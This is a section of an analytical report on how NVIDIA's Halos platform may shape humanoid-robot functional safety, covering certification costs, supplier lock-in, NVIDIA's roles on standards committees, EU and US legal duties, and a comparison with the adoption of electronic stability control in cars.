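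Agility wants developers to measure how often safety-related AI fails, identify the causes, and keep checking the models after robots enter service. Such evidence would be a better basis for judging Halos than the launch coverage. In *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI*, Blanchard (2026) calls Agility "an early validation point", although the integration had only just begun, but concedes that a single deployment doesn't establish an industry standard. Blanchard works for Futurum, a research firm that discloses past or present business with companies mentioned in the article.

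### Default designs and cheaper certification

A supplier that builds no robots can still influence how others build them, most simply by publishing a design that engineers can copy. Small teams often keep the parts and settings they start with, because every change takes time and may introduce a fault.

NVIDIA's most visible default design for humanoids, the reference humanoid it announced in Taipei (NVIDIA, 2026), does little for functional safety. It uses Jetson Thor, so a laboratory that copies it gets none of the safety support that comes with IGX Thor. If one of the laboratory's students starts a company, the prototype will probably use the same computer. If NVIDIA fitted the reference humanoid with an IGX module, a safety microcontroller and a working stop function, many more developers would begin with those parts. The robot would cost more, but start-ups would no longer have to add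 the safety equipment later.

NVIDIA can also make its preferred design cheaper to certify, because robot makers can reuse existing findings about the computer and system software. According to 杨, NVIDIA engineers will also help companies make necessary technical changes. For a small company, that advice could be more useful than the certificate. But NVIDIA then has to keep those engineers separate from the inspectors.

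The possible savings are uncertain. AGI-Signal (2026) writes in *机器人进工厂，先过英伟达这一关*, an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, that conventional certification takes four to five years and 15% to 25% of a project's budget. It estimates that Halos could shorten the process to about two years, but gives no source for these figures. Cutting four and a half years to two would eliminate 56% of the time. If the computer and its software account for 30% of the work and the tasks are done one after another, reusing all of NVIDIA's evidence would still leave more than three years. A humanoid maker would spend much of that time on balance, stopping distances and possible injuries, for which NVIDIA has no ready-made evidence.

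### Scarce components and the cost of switching

NVIDIA would have the most power if robot makers could not get a comparable computer elsewhere. It could then refuse to sell to a company that had no safety plan, or require an inspection before a robot went on sale. It has done neither, and anyone can buy Jetson Thor without joining a safety program. Most small developers will probably start that way.

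A robot maker that adopts Halos may find it hard to leave. AGI-Signal compares the platform with CUDA, the software NVIDIA introduced in 2006 for programming its graphics processors. NVIDIA gave CUDA away, supported university courses and added libraries that made new AI programs run well on its chips. AMD later sold a processor with 192 gigabytes of memory when NVIDIA's H100 had 80, but many customers stayed with NVIDIA because they would have had to adapt their software to switch. AGI-Signal argues that Halos adds a "compliance lock", because a company that changes its computer may also have to repeat its certification.

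Suppose a rival computer costs $1,000 less per robot, but switching to it requires $3 million of new failure analysis, testing and assessment. A robot maker would have to build 3,000 robots to recover the cost. A maker of a few hundred robots would stay with NVIDIA even if the rival computer were better.

The comparison with CUDA is useful but slightly overstated. Any certified part is expensive to replace, including a safety controller from Siemens. Unlike CUDA, IEC 61508 is open to every supplier, so a rival can have its own computer assessed against the same standard. Robot makers can also protect themselves by keeping the most important safety functions on a separate controller, as Agility did with its PLC. They could then replace the computer that runs the AI model without redesigning the emergency stop.

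### NVIDIA's seats on standards committees

NVIDIA also takes part in writing the rules that assessors will apply. In its technical post, it reported these roles:

| Work | Subject | NVIDIA's role |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electronic systems | Convenor |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety | Convenor |
| IEC TC 65, ad hoc group 30 | A temporary group within the industrial automation committee | Leader |
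| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Contributor |

A convenor runs a group of experts, plans its meetings and looks for wording that the members can accept. The convenor can influence which problems the group discusses first and which draft it starts from, but doesn't control the result, because national standards bodies vote on the draft international standard. Each country has one vote, no matter how many NVIDIA employees take part. The draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

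Much of a company's influence is therefore over technical details. For example, a group might have to decide whether a humanoid's safety function must run on a separate computer, or whether an isolated part of the main chip is enough. Requiring a separate computer would favor makers of industrial safety controllers, while accepting an isolated part would favor IGX Thor. Both positions have good technical arguments, and an NVIDIA engineer could sincerely support the one that helps NVIDIA.

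The best protection against a one-sided standard is having companies with different interests help write it. Agility Robotics helps lead the work on ISO 25785-1 and a related American technical report. It argues that consensus standards are better than separate corporate best practices because they draw on experience from the whole industry. But Agility is not fully independent of NVIDIA, which it lists among its strategic investors and partners, and both companies contribute to ISO 25785-1 and ISO/IEC TS 22440. The groups writing these standards also need rival chipmakers, manufacturers of safety controllers and representatives of the people who work near robots.

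NVIDIA's participation in committees is useful because few people understand how a large AI processor fails. A committee without them could write requirements that no one can meet, or miss a dangerous fault. NVIDIA could reduce the concern about its role by publishing its IGX application note, so that outsiders could compare the advice it gives customers with the wording it supports in committees.

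### The robot maker's legal duties

A robot maker remains responsible for the robot it sells, whichever computer it buys. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. The manufacturer has to assess the machine's risks, reduce them, prepare technical documents and declare that the machine meets the requirements. A Halos inspection certificate can be one of those documents, but it does not transfer these duties to NVIDIA.

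The regulation lets manufacturers of many machines assess conformity themselves. But for certain safety functions that use machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour", a notified body (an independent organization designated by an EU country) must take part in the assessment. NVIDIA's laboratory cannot be the notified body for a robot built around NVIDIA's own computer.

It is less clear which robots this covers. A person detector that keeps learning at the customer's site fits the description, but a manufacturer might argue that one with fixed weights does not, because its behavior no longer evolves after the sale. Skipping an outside assessment for that reason would be risky, since a fixed detector can also miss people.

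NVIDIA can also have legal duties, because a company that sells a safety component separately, including software, has obligations for that component. For products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, new EU product-liability rules also treat software as a product and let an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component. If a Thor chip failed to report a fault and a robot injured someone as a result, NVIDIA could face a claim alongside the robot maker. The case against NVIDIA would be much weaker if the robot maker had ignored the chip's error signal.

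In the United States, industrial robots need no federal approval before sale, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) holds employers responsible for safe workplaces, so warehouse operators have their own reason to ask for evidence that a robot is safe. Large customers may already influence safety practice more than NVIDIA does, because they can refuse to let a robot into their buildings, and by then NVIDIA has usually been paid for the computer. Agility writes that it learned much of what it knows about industrial safety from strict requirements at its first deployments, including one at Amazon in 2023.

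### Rival chips, in-house systems and Chinese makers

NVIDIA's influence also depends on how easily robot makers can use alternatives to its products. Qualcomm introduced a processor for humanoids, the Dragonwing IQ10, in January 2026 and said it was working with Figure on future computing. Tesla uses its own computer in its humanoid, Optimus. ABB and KUKA have long sold industrial robots with their own safety controllers, so they can use NVIDIA's simulators without giving up control of the functions that protect people.

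A company that runs GR00T on Jetson Thor may have no comparable safety system. NVIDIA's standards work would affect such a company only if a customer, an insurer or the law required the company to meet the standard. This is the largest gap in NVIDIA's influence, because the companies with the least safety experience are the most likely to choose the cheaper computer.

China has a large humanoid industry and could develop a separate safety practice. AGI-Signal reports that UBTech alone had received more than 800 million yuan (about $112 million) in orders for its Walker robots. The Taiwanese site that published Wang's *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors* (2026) also reported the launch of a Chinese robot operating system based on OpenHarmony, open-source software that began at Huawei. From April 2027, Chinese makers will also have to consider China's national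 humanoid standards.

The two industries are still closely connected. Unitree supplies the body of NVIDIA's reference humanoid, and AGI-Signal lists the Chinese sensor maker Hesai as a participant in the inspection laboratory. But the United States restricts exports of some NVIDIA chips to China and has changed its rules several times since 2022. A Chinese company that based its safety case on IGX Thor would have to repeat much of the work if a new rule cut off its supply. This risk gives it a reason to choose a domestic computer even if IGX Thor is better. A Chinese company that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European requirements whichever computer it uses.

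### What robot makers could gain from a common platform

The best argument for a common platform is that small companies cannot learn about rare faults on their own. Suppose a fault in the computer's software appears once per million operating hours. A company with 50 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would see it about once every five years and might dismiss it as a fluke. If 10,000 robots from many companies used the same software, the fault would appear about every nine days. NVIDIA could spot the pattern, correct the software and warn all the companies using it.

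This works only if robot makers report faults and NVIDIA passes on what it learns. A company may not want its competitors to know that its robot nearly hit someone. NVIDIA could remove the customer's name and publish the conditions, the software version and the fault. A requirement to report serious incidents would be better still, because companies with the most to hide tend not to report voluntarily.

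Companies that don't have to repeat the chip analysis can also spend more on braking tests, falls and the hazards of their own robots. At the Halos launch, Laurie Locascio, who heads the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), made a related argument that standardized assessment would help companies evaluate increasingly complex systems. Locascio has an interest in the program, since ANAB, which accredited NVIDIA's laboratory, is part of ANSI. The argument still holds as long as the certifier checks how each company uses the platform.

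If two humanoids recorded missed detections and protective stops in the same format, a warehouse operator could see which one worked better near people. NVIDIA is well placed to set that format because its software already collects error signals from the robot's computer. So far, it has put more effort into a common architecture than into common measures of how robots affect people nearby.

### Shared faults and dependence on one seller

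A flaw in NVIDIA's safety software could make 10,000 robots dangerous on the same day. If NVIDIA found that the software sometimes failed to pass on a stop signal, the safest response would be to halt every affected robot until NVIDIA had a fix. Warehouses that relied on those robots would lose money every hour, and their managers would press for permission to keep running them. If robot makers used a mix of platforms, a flaw in one would halt fewer robots, but each platform would have fewer users to discover its flaws.

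Depending on one seller also exposes robot makers to its business decisions. NVIDIA could raise prices, or it could stop supporting an older product, as it did with its error-diagnostics package for Jetson. A factory robot may work for ten years or more, so its maker needs to know who will fix its safety software in its later years. NVIDIA offers up to ten years of support for IGX Thor, but a robot sold late in that period could outlast that support.

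A common platform could also narrow the range of safety designs that engineers consider. NVIDIA sells powerful computers, so its solutions tend to use more computing, with cameras, learned detectors and software that monitors them. A lighter arm, a lower walking speed or a simple fence may protect people better in some workplaces, but NVIDIA doesn't sell these. Committee members and assessors who see mostly NVIDIA-style designs could come to treat complicated solutions as normal.

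Buyers may also take the platform's name as proof that the robot is safe. *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era*, from the organizer of the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, cautions that Halos is a set of tools and methods, not a "magic safety guarantee". Quartz, however, wrote that robot makers could "complete safety testing" at NVIDIA's laboratory, although the laboratory's accredited procedure is a review of documents.

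In an interview quoted in Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots*, Daniela Rus, director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, asks how a robot will respond when its AI model gives it a wrong command. No common computer can solve this problem by itself. The response of a robot with Halos depends on which safety functions the maker has added and whether they can stop that movement in time.

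### How stability control became standard in cars

Suppliers have changed safety practice before. In the 1990s, Mercedes-Benz and the German parts supplier Bosch developed electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control of a skidding car. Sensors compare the direction the driver is steering with the way the car is turning. If the car starts to spin, the system brakes individual wheels to correct its direction.

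Mercedes introduced stability control in an expensive model in 1995. Two years later, a Swedish car magazine tipped over the new A-Class, a small family car, in a sudden swerve. Mercedes responded by fitting stability control to every A-Class, which brought the technology to a much cheaper car. Other suppliers sold similar systems, and researchers could soon compare the crash records of cars with and without them.

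Regulators found those records persuasive. In 2007, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that stability control prevented 34% of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59% in sport utility vehicles. It required the technology in all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. The rule described what a system had to do and set a driving test, but didn't require Bosch's product. In the test, the car travels at 80 kilometers per hour while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other. One second after the steering ends, the car may be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20%.

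Robotics shares only some of the conditions that made this possible:

| Condition for stability control | Humanoids and Halos in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The supplier's system carried out the protective action | Partly: IGX Thor helps detect people, but the robot maker provides the stop |
| Large numbers of crashes revealed the benefit | No: Digit 5 was not due to be fully available until early 2027 |
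| Several suppliers sold equivalent systems | Partly: many sell safety controllers, but fewer sell powerful AI computers with safety support |
| Regulators could test the result | Not yet: the standard for balancing robots is still a draft |
| The law required the function in every new vehicle | No: the law requires a safe machine but doesn't prescribe a system like Halos |

The most serious difference from Bosch's case is the lack of accident data. Bosch could point to millions of cars on public roads, where police recorded crashes independently of the manufacturer. Most humanoids work on private premises, in small numbers and often behind barriers. Without a duty to report injuries and near misses in a common format, researchers may not be able to tell whether robots with Halos hurt fewer people than those without it.

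A test of how safely robots stop could come sooner. An assessor could have a humanoid walk at its top speed with its heaviest load, trigger a stop at random points in its stride, and measure how far it travels before stopping and how often it falls. NVIDIA's customers would have to pass the same test as companies that use a rival chip or a simple safety controller. NVIDIA could support such a test in the ISO 25785-1 committee, even though it would give IGX Thor no advantage unless the computer helped robots stop more safely.
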